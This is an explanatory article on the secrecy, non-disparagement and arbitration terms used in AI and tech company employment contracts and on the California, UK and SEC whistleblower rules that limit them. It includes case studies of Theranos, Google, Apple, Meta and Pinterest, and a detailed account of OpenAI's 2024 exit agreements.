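# Nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms in AI company employment contracts, and the whistleblower laws that limit them

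## What makes an employment agreement suppressive?

A suppressive term is a contract term that forbids, penalises or discourages a disclosure the law protects. Most appear in ordinary employment paperwork, especially in nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), where an employee promises not to reveal specified information, and in non-disparagement clauses, where an employee promises not to criticise the company. Some non-disparagement clauses prohibit even truthful criticism based on public facts. Employers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets. But secrecy can also hide crimes and dangers, and whistleblower laws protect people who report these through certain channels. Contract law and whistleblower law conflict when an employee has promised not to disclose something that a statute entitles them to report.

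AI companies became a well-known example in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign very broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity, meaning shares or profit units they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. California and Connecticut have since passed laws, both in force in 2026, that limit what developers of the largest AI models may put in an employee's contract.

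### The documents

A company's legal terms can bind people before they are hired. Under OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement*, anyone who submits an application agrees that a single private arbitrator will decide covered disputes with the company.

An offer letter sets pay, title and start date, and often makes the job conditional on signing other agreements. CapEdge reproduces one from a securities filing by the cancer-testing company GRAIL. It requires the recruit to sign the company's standard agreement on proprietary information and inventions, and to resolve disputes through "final, binding and confidential arbitration".

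The confidentiality agreement usually comes with the offer or in the first days of work. It defines the company's confidential information and forbids the employee to reveal it, typically until long after the job ends. A recruit can in principle refuse to sign, but LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that very few people seriously consider quitting over it while they fill in hiring paperwork.

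An equity plan governs how shares vest and what the company may do with them afterwards, such as buying them back or cancelling them. The plan matters more at AI companies than at most employers. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites self-reported data that put median engineer pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Plan documents can therefore put conditions on roughly $245,000 to $317,000 of that pay each year.

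The separation agreement comes last. The company offers severance pay or another benefit, and in return the departing employee signs a general release, which gives up legal claims against the employer, and often makes new promises of silence. Vesting normally ends at this point. In a letter acknowledging a resignation, OpenAI (2024) told the employee that their units would stop vesting on the last day of employment. The pressure to sign is greatest at this stage because the employee can see exactly what they would lose by refusing.

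### Seven kinds of term

All the sample wording that follows is invented, though most of it has close relatives in real contracts.

The most common kind of suppressive term is a broad confidentiality clause, such as "Employee shall not disclose to any third party any non-public information relating to the Company's business." Such a clause covers whistleblowing and disclosures to regulators even if it mentions neither. In *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined agreements used by BlueLinx, a building-products distributor. Some of them defined confidential information as "data and information relating to the business of BlueLinx" that an employee had learned through the job. Under a definition like that, an alarming safety test result is as confidential as a customer list. LawAI suggests that some companies deter whistleblowers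 unintentionally, by drafting as broadly as they can to be safe.

A non-disparagement clause restricts statements based on their effect, regardless of where the information came from. If the clause reads "Employee shall not make any statement that could harm the reputation of the Company or its officers," an employee could breach it with a critique based entirely on the company's published papers. Some versions have no end date: researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain were protesting a lifetime ban in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Others are included by default. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that his company used to routinely include standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and that it began removing them once it recognised that the practice conflicted with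 its mission.

An agreement can also suppress speech by requiring its own secrecy, as in "Employee shall not disclose the existence or terms of this Agreement." A person bound by this term cannot explain why they are silent or warn colleagues who are about to receive the same document. Outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because they have no complaints or because an agreement forbids them to speak.

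An agreement can be suppressive even if it lets employees go to the authorities, if they must first notify the company or get its consent. Such a clause might read, "Employee shall give the Legal Department ten days' written notice before providing Confidential Information to any government body." Employees who comply identify themselves to the company as whistleblowers before they have told the authority anything. In the BlueLinx case, the SEC objected that departing employees had to choose between identifying themselves in this way and possibly losing their severance pay. *SEC Issues Cease-and-Desist Order Against Severance Agreement Clause Limiting Whistleblowers' Rights*, by Griffith and Jones, describes an earlier case against the contractor KBR, which had forbidden employees to discuss internal investigation interviews without advance authorisation from its general counsel.

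Some agencies pay people whose information leads to a successful case, and a company can ask employees to give up that money: "Employee waives any monetary recovery arising from a complaint to a government agency." Employees who sign this can still report, but they lose the financial incentive to do so. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012, an average of around $5 million each.

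Forfeiture and damages clauses penalize employees for breaking the duties of silence that other clauses impose. For example, a clause might read, "Upon any breach, Employee forfeits all vested units and shall pay the Company $100,000." Brink's, the cash-transport company, had a confidentiality agreement that barred disclosure to any third party without its written approval. The SEC (2022) found that in 2015, shortly after the agency had brought its first whistleblower protection case, Brink's added liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance) of $75,000 for each violation. Thousands of new employees signed that agreement every year.

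Private arbitration is the hardest of the seven to classify. The clause reads, "All disputes arising from employment shall go to confidential, binding arbitration." An employee who has signed this can still write to any regulator. But if the company fires them for it, they can't sue in public court, and so they lose some confidence that the legal protection will work when they need it. Ganz and Koch consider this obstacle serious enough that they want statutes to bar companies from requiring arbitration before a whistleblower seeks relief.

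### Protected disclosures and a test for terms

Whether a whistleblower law protects a disclosure depends on who makes it, what it is about, who receives it, and what the speaker believes. Section 1107.1(a) of the California Labor Code, which FindLaw prints in full, sets a requirement for each. The speaker must be a "covered employee", roughly someone whose job includes assessing or managing specified serious AI risks. The disclosure must concern either a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from what the act calls a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law. The recipient must be the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows the danger or the breach.

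Statutes set each element differently, and newcomers most often misjudge the one about belief. Under a reasonable-belief standard, an employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if, according to Ganz and Koch, a reasonable person of similar expertise in the same position would have believed the same. Illinois requires a "good faith belief", which emphasizes honesty. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the California law opens the company's anonymous internal channel to reports made in good faith but protects the reporter from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause. An honest employee with thin evidence can therefore use the channel properly and still lack a claim under that section if the company identifies and punishes them.

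A contract term is suppressive to the extent that it forbids, penalises or discourages disclosures that meet all four elements of at least one whistleblower statute. British law takes the same approach. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), voids a provision only "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure by the worker, and the rest of the provision stays in force.

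Suppose an engineer runs safety tests at a Californian company that the act covers. She has good evidence that a new model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen that could kill thousands, and she writes to the Attorney General. All four elements are present, so a confidentiality clause is suppressive to the extent that it forbids her letter. If she sends the same letter to a newspaper, section 1107.1(a) does not cover it, because the press is not on the list of recipients. The section also does not cover a letter from an outside contractor, a letter based only on an anonymous rumour, or a letter about the model's poor arithmetic. Another statute might still prohibit the clause in those cases.

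It follows that the same contract sentence can be harmless in one state and suppressive in another, that it can become suppressive as soon as a legislature widens P, and that most NDAs are partly good and partly bad. For example, a single clause may keep model weights from competitors, which is legitimate, but also keep test results from the Attorney General, which is not.

### Carve-outs, clear and vague

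The usual fix is a carve-out, wording that exempts certain disclosures from the duty of silence. Suppose an agreement says only, "Employee shall not disclose Confidential Information to any third party." The Attorney General is a third party, so the engineer's letter breaches the clause, and the clause fails the test. Suppose the agreement also says, "Nothing in this Agreement limits Employee's right to report a suspected violation of law or a danger to public health or safety to any government agency, without notice to the Company." Her letter then clearly does not breach the agreement, and the company is still protected against disclosures to competitors and reporters. In the notation above, the carve-out removes a set of disclosures from R, and the term passes if no disclosure in P remains in R.

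BlueLinx's older agreements let a former employee reveal confidential information only when "compelled by law and after notice to BlueLinx". This exception covers a response to a subpoena. It does not cover a voluntary report to a regulator, because whistleblower law protects such a report without requiring it. Phrases such as "except as required by law" have the same defect. A lawyer might argue that they also defer to whistleblower statutes, but that is a lot to ask a worried employee to rely on. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Examiners Focus on Investment Adviser and Broker-Dealer Compliance With Whistleblower Rules* (2016), SEC examiners look specifically for confidentiality terms that permit disclosure only as required by law, with no exception for voluntary communication about possible violations. The SEC's *Examining Whistleblower Rule Compliance* (2016) states that the examiners'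 list of such terms is a staff view, on which the Commission itself expressed no view.

In 2013 BlueLinx revised its forms and made them worse in one respect. The new text allowed employees to file charges with the SEC and other agencies "if applicable law requires that Employee be permitted to do so", a condition that few people could apply without a lawyer. It also required employees to waive any award. About 160 employees signed. The company settled in 2016 without admitting the findings, paid $265,000 and adopted a replacement clause. That clause covers all federal, state and local agencies, naming several, lets employees hand over documents "without notice to the Company", and preserves their right to an award.

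A clear carve-out can also be inadequate because it was written for the wrong statute or covers too narrow a subject. US trade secret law gives employers a reason to include a standard notice about whistleblower immunity in their confidentiality agreements, but the SEC found that notice insufficient in the Brink's case and required wording that mentions the SEC by name, according to Epstein Becker Green's *DTSA Whistleblower Language May Be Required, but Is It Sufficient?*. For non-disparagement terms that touch on working conditions, California requires a sentence, reproduced in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), preserving the right to discuss "unlawful acts in the workplace" and other conduct the employee has reason to think unlawful. That sentence doesn't cover a dangerous model that breaks no law. The US government's own standard language, in the Department of Justice's *Notice to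 Contractors*, is broader because it preserves existing rights to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" as well as violations of law.

### Four ways the law can respond

A legislature can forbid companies to write suppressive terms. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) does this for securities cases by banning "any action to impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation. A regulator can then act on the contract alone, without showing that it stopped anyone from reporting. The BlueLinx order identifies no employee whom the clauses had stopped, and Brink's paid $400,000 on the same basis. But a ban needs an enforcer who gets to see the contract, and it does not by itself settle whether a term already written is still binding.

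Some whistleblower laws void the term, so an employee whom the company sues can answer that the promise never had legal effect. In Britain, section 43J voids a provision in so far as it purports to preclude a protected disclosure. Section 23 of Ireland's whistleblower statute, which the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014) sets out, goes a little further and voids any provision in so far as it purports to "prohibit or restrict" one. The word "restrict" may matter, because a duty to notify the company first arguably restricts a report without precluding it. A company faces no penalty merely for having void terms in its contracts, though, and an employee who reads them may not know that they are void.

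Laws against retaliation restrict what an employer can do after a report, such as firing or demoting the person who made it, but they don't change the contract itself. The whistleblower can usually sue or complain to an agency, and may win compensation or get the job back. These laws help most while the whistleblower still has a job to lose. Someone who left a year ago worries more about being sued or losing their shares, and whether a retaliation statute covers those actions depends on its wording.

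Section 1833(b) of title 18, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2021), makes people immune from liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law" for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of its contracts cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney fees from an employee who never received the notice. The quoted words cover trade secret claims but do not mention contract claims, such as a claim that the employee broke an NDA.

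Each response leaves a gap that another fills, so advocates tend to ask for all of them. The recommendations in the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* include banning retaliation and policies that block reports, making NDAs that cover protected information unenforceable, and allowing employees to share trade secrets with oversight bodies. California's section 1107.1(a) forbids both retaliation and contracts that block reports.

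### When the danger is lawful

The subject is the most troublesome of the four elements for AI. Many whistleblower laws protect only reports that somebody has broken a law. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry and is strong in other ways, but it has this limit, as does the trade secret immunity. In a 2024 open letter asking for a "right to warn", current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this limit, writing that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

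Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company that trains a leading model. A routine internal evaluation shows that, with a little effort, users can get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. A creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but an employee deciding whether to report needs to know before then whether the company has broken the law, and nobody can say with confidence. Bullock and Arnold compare this to Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took years to decide whether such services were legal, and by then successors with slightly different technology had raised the question again.

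If the only available statute protects only reports of illegality, a warning about a dangerous but lawful model is not in P, and an NDA that forbids the warning passes the test. Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but LawAI objects that employees cannot predict when courts will do so, so the agreement deters them anyway.

Legislatures in other fields have protected workers who report dangers, whether or not the danger breaks a law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) cite the federal railroad statute, which protects a worker who reports a "hazardous safety or security condition", and the Illinois statute, which covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety. A Colorado bill on AI would have protected reports of substantial risk "even if the developer is not out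 of compliance with any law".

The main argument for caution is that "danger" can be interpreted very broadly. LawAI itself warns that an overbroad law would let a company obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them, and that publicly disclosing a dangerous capability could help other people reproduce it. The usual compromise protects only reports of substantial and specific dangers made to the government or within the company, which excludes speculative fears and disclosures to the press. Even Ganz and Koch, who want protection for dangers of every kind, advise against asking American legislators to protect public disclosure, because they say this would be unprecedented in the United States.

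Newer AI statutes address the gap in two ways. They protect some reports of danger even when the danger breaks no law, and they require developers to be honest, so concealing a danger can itself be a reportable violation. California now does both, but only for risks above a high threshold, generally more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example would cost tens of millions of dollars. An employee who reported them could not count on either protection unless the attacks also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

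## How have such terms been used elsewhere in technology companies?

Technology companies were using broad secrecy terms long before AI companies drew attention to them. In five well-known cases, at Theranos, Google, Apple, Meta and Pinterest, employees signed the terms when they joined or when they left. Only Meta started formal proceedings against the person who spoke, in private arbitration. The other companies relied on lawyers' letters, dismissal or the signed document alone. These cases probably understate how much more common threats are than lawsuits, because a threat that works leaves no public record.

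### Theranos: letters but no lawsuit

Theranos, a California company, claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Its employees signed confidentiality agreements. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, describes what happened to two young employees who left in 2014 after seeing unreliable test results.

Lawyers for Theranos put pressure on two former employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung. Shultz's grandfather George Shultz, the former US secretary of state, sat on the company's board. In 2015 the lawyers confronted Tyler at his grandfather's house with papers accusing him of leaking trade secrets, and pressed him to sign a statement about his contact with the press. He refused. His parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, and Theranos never sued him. Cheung had worked in the laboratory. A man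 waiting outside her new workplace handed her a letter from the company's law firm that threatened a lawsuit.

Cheung then wrote to the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories. Its inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in 2016 the agency revoked the Theranos laboratory's certificate. The company dissolved in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. No court ruled on whether the confidentiality agreements could have stopped Shultz or Cheung from speaking. They had less legal protection than they would today, because Congress did not create the federal trade secret immunity for whistleblowers until May 2016.

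### Google: the agreement signed on joining

In April 2016 a product manager at Nest, Google's smart-home business, lost his job for allegedly breaking the company's confidentiality guidelines. *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism* (Albergotti, 2023) reports that he had posted complaints about management on Facebook. He says that Google falsely accused him of passing memes about working conditions to the press. Google reinstated him within about two months and promoted him. He sued anyway, as John Doe, and other current and former workers joined him.

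Google's hiring agreement forbade employees to disclose "any information in any form that relates to Google or Google's business" to any third party without written authorisation, unless it was already generally known. The duty continued after the job ended, and departing staff confirmed in an exit certificate that they would keep to it. The workers' *Sixth Amended and Supplemental Complaint* (2022) alleges that Google's rules treated everything as confidential, "from the location of a water cooler to serious violations of the law". It also alleges that the rules discouraged staff from speaking plainly about dangerous product defects even inside the company, because a court or the government might obtain what they wrote.

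One training exercise in the case resembles the situation of an AI safety tester. A fictional employee worries that Google is rushing a product called the gStroller to market despite safety concerns, and drafts an email to his manager. The training tells staff to leave out a passage where he predicts that Google will be sued "left and right" and says that he and his manager might be personally liable for negligence.

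Doe and his colleagues sued under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees claim penalties for labour law violations on the state's behalf. Their hiring agreement was also an arbitration agreement, but California's courts did not then let employers use one to block a claim made for the state. The trial judge nearly ended the case early by dismissing the confidentiality claims, ruling that they were for the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to decide. The NLRB is the federal agency that protects workers who act together over pay and conditions.

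The California Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge in September 2020. *John Doe et al. v. Google, Inc., et al* (2020) distinguishes the federal act, which is concerned with collective action, from the state statutes, which protect employees as individuals and together amount to "an employee anti-gag rule". The court also cited an NLRB decision that the federal act does not protect an employee who reports concerns about patient care in a nursing home. A warning about a dangerous AI model seems much closer to that report than to a dispute about pay.

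The trial court ruled on the documents in January 2022, and the workers won on only one point. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial* (2022) holds that the definition of confidential information was so broad that it effectively barred workers from joining a competitor, a restriction that California law voids. A broad definition can have this effect because an engineer can hardly take a new job without using something she learned in the old one.

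The same definition survived the whistleblowing challenge. The judge acknowledged that the confidentiality section, taken alone, purported to restrict employees from reporting legal violations. But a later section treated disclosures to "any state, federal, or other governmental agency" as protected activity, and the company told staff in its code of conduct to report violations internally. The workers had not explained why these provisions were inadequate. The judge thought the gStroller exercise showed the opposite of suppression, since the fictional employee did send his manager the email after cutting the legal language.

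That reading is partly fair, since the exercise includes no instruction to hide a hazard. But an employee who has learned to remove every suggestion of illegality or negligence from an email may well write a weaker warning. The judge was deciding only whether the documents were unlawful on their face, not whether they left employees free to speak in practice. The workers had argued that such exceptions meant little because Google threatened people for disclosing anything at all.

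The parties settled before a trial could test that argument. Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays California, Workers Largest PAGA-Only Settlement* (2023) puts the total at $27 million, of which $9 million went to the workers' lawyers. After other deductions, the state took three quarters of the remaining $17.66 million. The rest went to 96,939 employees, an average of about $46 each. The state labour agency credited the case with getting Google to change its policies and notify employees of their rights. Google admitted no wrongdoing and, according to Albergotti, maintained that its policies had never unlawfully limited what employees could say about their working conditions or violations of law.

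Doe had also complained to the NLRB, which settled separately with Google. Google agreed to post a notice for 60 days telling employees that they could discuss their working conditions with each other and with the press. After Google later lost an antitrust trial over its search business, it told staff not to discuss the case inside or outside the company. A union complained, and PYMNTS reports that Google agreed in another NLRB settlement to stop enforcing overly broad restrictions on such discussion.

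### Apple: pressure from shareholders

In 2021 the investment firm Nia Impact Capital proposed that Apple report publicly on the risks of contract terms that conceal harassment and discrimination. Apple asked the SEC to let it keep the proposal off the shareholder ballot, arguing that its policy already left employees free to speak about such conduct. Cher Scarlett, a software engineer who was leaving the company, then disclosed the separation agreement Apple had offered her. It included a statement for her to use about her departure, which said that after 18 months she had decided to pursue other opportunities.

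SEC staff refused Apple's request, and in March 2022 just over half of the votes cast supported the proposal. The vote was not binding, but Apple later committed to letting employees discuss unlawful conduct in the workplace. The shareholders won this change without anyone having to prove that a particular clause was illegal.

The NLRB took longer to act on a 2021 complaint about Apple's confidentiality rules from another former employee, Ashley Gjøvik. In 2024, its lawyers issued a formal complaint alleging that Apple made employees sign unlawfully broad terms. Apple denied breaking the law and settled in 2025.

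### Meta: the agreement signed on leaving

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 until the company fired her in August 2017. Her severance agreement sent disputes to arbitration and barred her from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its executives and its employees.

Wynn-Williams and Meta disagree about how freely she signed. In her *Complaint* (2026), she alleges that Meta would not reimburse her for more than $300,000 in business expenses unless she signed. She also alleges that she needed to sign to keep health cover for herself and her two children while she was still dealing with complications from childbirth. According to Eslinger (2026) in *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, Meta responds that she agreed to arbitration when she accepted a payout of $780,000.

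She later took her concerns to the SEC, the Department of Justice and Congress, and in March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*. Among other things, it accuses a senior executive of sexual harassment and the company of being ready to give the Chinese Communist Party access to user data. Meta began arbitration on March 7, days before publication, according to Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arb. Award and Motion for P.I* (2026), filed on her behalf.

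An emergency arbitrator ruled on March 12, the day after the book came out, without hearing from Wynn-Williams. Her lawyers say Meta sent its notice to an email address she had not used in years. TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment* reports that the arbitrator wrote that Meta "has established a likelihood of success on the merits" of its contract claim. His interim order forbade her to promote the book or disparage Meta, whether or not she believed her comments were true, according to The Washington Times (2025). It also required her to stop publication as far as she could.

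She could do little about that, and the arbitrator had no power over her publisher, Macmillan, which had never signed the agreement. Macmillan told Fortune (2025) that the order did not affect it and that it would keep promoting the book, which stayed on sale although she could not talk about it.

Meta says that Wynn-Williams's book is full of false claims. If Meta had sued for defamation, she could have defended herself by proving that what she wrote was true, but truth is not a defense under a clause that bans critical comments. The publisher pointed out that the arbitrator's order does not refer to the claims in the book.

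PPC Land reports that Meta's arbitration demand also seeks $50,000 for each breach of the clause, further damages and any proceeds of the book that stem from the breaches. In March 2026 Meta asked for an additional sanction of $1,500 for each violation of the interim order. Wynn-Williams says that she has avoided mentioning Meta or the book in public, and that Meta treats almost any public appearance as promotion. If the arbitrator accepts Meta's view, the total could grow each time she speaks in public, whatever the subject.

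In June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to throw out the order and the severance agreement. She argued that she had signed under duress, that the order violated the First Amendment, that a federal statute on sexual harassment claims barred the arbitration, and that Meta had publicly promised not to enforce such terms. On September 4 the judge ruled that she had waited too long. According to *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026), the judge found that she had waived her challenge by taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for more than a year. A former employee who receives an arbitration demand may therefore have to contest it in court almost at once, and at her own expense.

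*Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the order against the former Meta employee was still in force in December 2026. The order was an emergency measure granted in five days, and by then it had restricted her for more than twenty months.

### Pinterest and the Silenced No More Act

California changed its law on such agreements after Wynn-Williams signed hers. The change began with Ifeoma Ozoma, who worked on public policy at Pinterest and left in 2020 with a separation agreement containing a nondisclosure clause. That June, she and a colleague, Aerica Shimizu Banks, publicly accused the company of underpaying them and discriminating against them as Black women, but Pinterest did not sue either of them.

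Ozoma had taken a legal risk. A state law in force since 2019 already voided terms in some settlements that hid facts about sexual harassment or sex discrimination, but it did not mention race. A Black woman describing how her employer had treated her might therefore be protected when she spoke about sex discrimination but not when she spoke about race discrimination. Ozoma helped draft and promote a bill to close this gap. State senator Connie Leyva introduced it, and it took effect as the Silenced No More Act on January 1, 2022. In a settlement with shareholders, Pinterest agreed to release former employees from nondisclosure terms that covered race or sex discrimination.

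The first of the act's two main parts amends section 1001 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which governs settlements of claims filed in court or with an agency. It voids terms that hide the facts of any workplace harassment, discrimination or retaliation that the state's civil rights law forbids, such as discrimination based on race, religion or disability. The parties can still keep the amount paid secret.

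The second part, section 12964.5 of the Government Code, applies to ordinary employment and separation agreements. It requires some non-disparagement clauses to include the sentence about "unlawful acts in the workplace". It also forbids any term that stops an employee from disclosing such acts, including anything she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful, and makes any such term unenforceable. An employer offering a separation agreement must tell the employee that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so.

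Section 12964.5 does not restrict disclosures to a list of approved recipients, but it covers only some subjects. Employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace. Had Wynn-Williams signed her agreement in 2022, the act would have protected her account of sexual harassment. Her chapters on China would have been less clearly protected, because she would have needed reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful and would have had to show that it counted as an act "in the workplace".

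The safety engineer with the pathogen results is in a worse position. She can tell a newspaper if her manager harasses her, whatever her contract says, but she cannot rely on the act to tell it about the pathogen, because building a dangerous model is not in itself an unlawful act in the workplace. Her position improves if the two subjects overlap. If the company illegally demoted her for raising the problem, for example, she could describe the retaliation and perhaps as much about the model as she needed to explain it. She might also argue that a false safety report, written at the office in breach of the state's AI law, is an unlawful act in the workplace. The wording allows that argument, but the legislature wrote it with harassment and discrimination in mind, and she could not be sure that a court would agree.

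## What did OpenAI ask departing employees to sign?

In return for silence, OpenAI offered departing employees only the equity they had already earned. Meta, by contrast, says it paid Sarah Wynn-Williams when she signed its severance agreement. Kelsey Piper made OpenAI's arrangement public on May 17, 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Five days later, the news site Vox, where she worked, published her second article and the main documents.

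OpenAI asked employees who resigned to sign a release. A holding company's agreement let OpenAI cancel their vested units, and they received a letter explaining that they had to sign the release to avoid this.

### The power over vested units

OpenAI's employees held profit units rather than ordinary shares. The units were in Aestas Management Company, which held a stake in Aestas, LLC. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of the units normally vest after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. Tech workers tend to assume that vested equity is theirs for good, and Vox compares taking it away to clawing back salary.

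Under Section 7.5(c), anyone who left had 60 days to give the company a general release of claims, or their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". The cancellation took effect from the day they left, so they would also have to return any money they had received from the units since then.

An employee who read this section on joining would probably have expected to sign an ordinary release, with no promise of silence. But the section also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and the one OpenAI chose went much further. A departing employee could have argued that those words let the company settle the details of a release, not add unrelated duties to it. No court is known to have ruled on this, and an employee who tested the argument would have risked losing what could be millions of dollars.

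The agreement gave the company other leverage too. The company could cancel the vested units of anyone it removed for cause, or whose continued membership it judged in good faith to be "materially adverse" to its interests. Vox describes this power as covering any employee the company dismissed, which is broader than the text, though a company might well decide that a prominent critic meets the "materially adverse" standard. The company could also buy out a former employee at fair market value whenever it liked, which would end their share in any later growth.

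It also controlled when people could sell. Nobody could transfer units without its consent, and its manager, another OpenAI company, decided who could join tender offers, the occasional organised sales that let people with equity in a private company turn it into cash.

### Seven days to sign

In the letter it sent to acknowledge a resignation in 2024, OpenAI told employees with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units. But the release itself became "null and void" unless the employee signed it within seven days.

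In two cases Vox reviewed, OpenAI insisted on the shorter deadline. One employee asked for another week to review the documents, and a representative replied that the release had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks. The company warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that it was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A week is very little time to find a lawyer who can explain how a release, a unit grant and two holding companies relate to each other.

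Most people signed. One former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. The company then sent new documents, replacing its warning that he could lose his units with a warning that if he did not sign he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still own the equity, but he might never be able to sell it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned over safety concerns, also refused to sign the agreement, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Under the letter's terms, refusing put all his vested units at risk. But because he never accepted the release's secrecy terms, he was freer to discuss its contents than the people who signed.

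### What the release contained

Contracts generally need each side to give something. The employee's only reward for signing OpenAI's exit agreement was to "retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". Courts don't usually count letting someone keep their own property as giving them anything. But Section 7.5(c) made the units conditional, so OpenAI could present keeping them as a benefit.

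In return, the employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI or its directors, employees, equity holders or lawyers. The promise had no end date. A defamatory statement has to be false, but the clause listed disparaging statements separately, so it seems to have also covered true criticism. The clause applied only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". That limit might exclude a measured technical critique, but a former employee would take a risk by relying on it.

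The employee also had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". They could tell their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, partner, parents and children, but were liable if any of those people told anyone else. An employee could hardly say they had promised not to criticise OpenAI without revealing a term, although the clause did not mention the agreement's existence.

Anyone who broke these promises was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. If the company proved a breach, it could also recover the equity and its legal fees. Departing employees could lose their equity either by refusing to sign or by speaking out after they signed.

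Suppose a former researcher signs and later writes a blog post arguing from published papers, without revealing any secrets, that OpenAI's safety tests are too weak. OpenAI could still take her to private arbitration in San Francisco, ask for an order to take the post down, and claim her vested units. It would have to prove that the post was disparaging, and it could claim damages only for losses it could show. If she deleted the post to avoid this, she couldn't tell her readers about the non-disparagement clause.

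### Reports to the authorities

It is less clear whether the release also restricted reports to government. Paragraph 5 provides that nothing in it prevents the employee from "giving information to, or fully participating in, any claim, hearing or investigation" before a state or federal agency. This is much better than BlueLinx's exception for disclosures "compelled by law" because it covers voluntary cooperation. An employee might still wonder whether it covers a tip sent before any investigation exists.

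Paragraph 12 forbids the employee to disclose proprietary information, including the company's policies, practices and "operational procedures", without the written consent of OpenAI's chief operating officer. It has no exception of its own for regulators. It also leaves in force the confidentiality agreement that the employee signed on joining. The exception in paragraph 5 covers only the release, not that earlier agreement. An engineer who wanted to warn the Attorney General about dangerous test results could cite paragraph 5, but a cautious lawyer might advise her to read the earlier agreement first.

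The release also took away some of the reasons to report. Employees gave up any money they might receive if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf, and they waived existing whistleblowing and retaliation claims, except those that cannot legally be waived. So an employee whom OpenAI had punished for raising a safety concern might have had to give up a lawsuit to keep her equity.

### What the company's leaders knew

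Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on May 18, the day after the first article. He wrote that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do that if people declined to sign. He admitted that earlier exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Altman had signed the Aestas agreement on April 10, 2023. Vox found that all three signatures on its last page were his. He agreed to the terms but may not have read them, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. Still, section 7.5(c) is an important term in an agreement about ownership. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

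Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that "The team did catch this ~month ago." He took responsibility for the delay. But his signature, as general counsel, is on the 2024 letter, which is only a few paragraphs long and states the condition in a single sentence, so the condition seems hard to miss.

The claim that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested units may well be true, and Vox reported no case in which it had. But it is a weak defence, because a threat can get people to sign even if it is never carried out, and excluding someone from a tender offer does not cancel any units. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but that doesn't establish whether they could sell if they had refused to sign.

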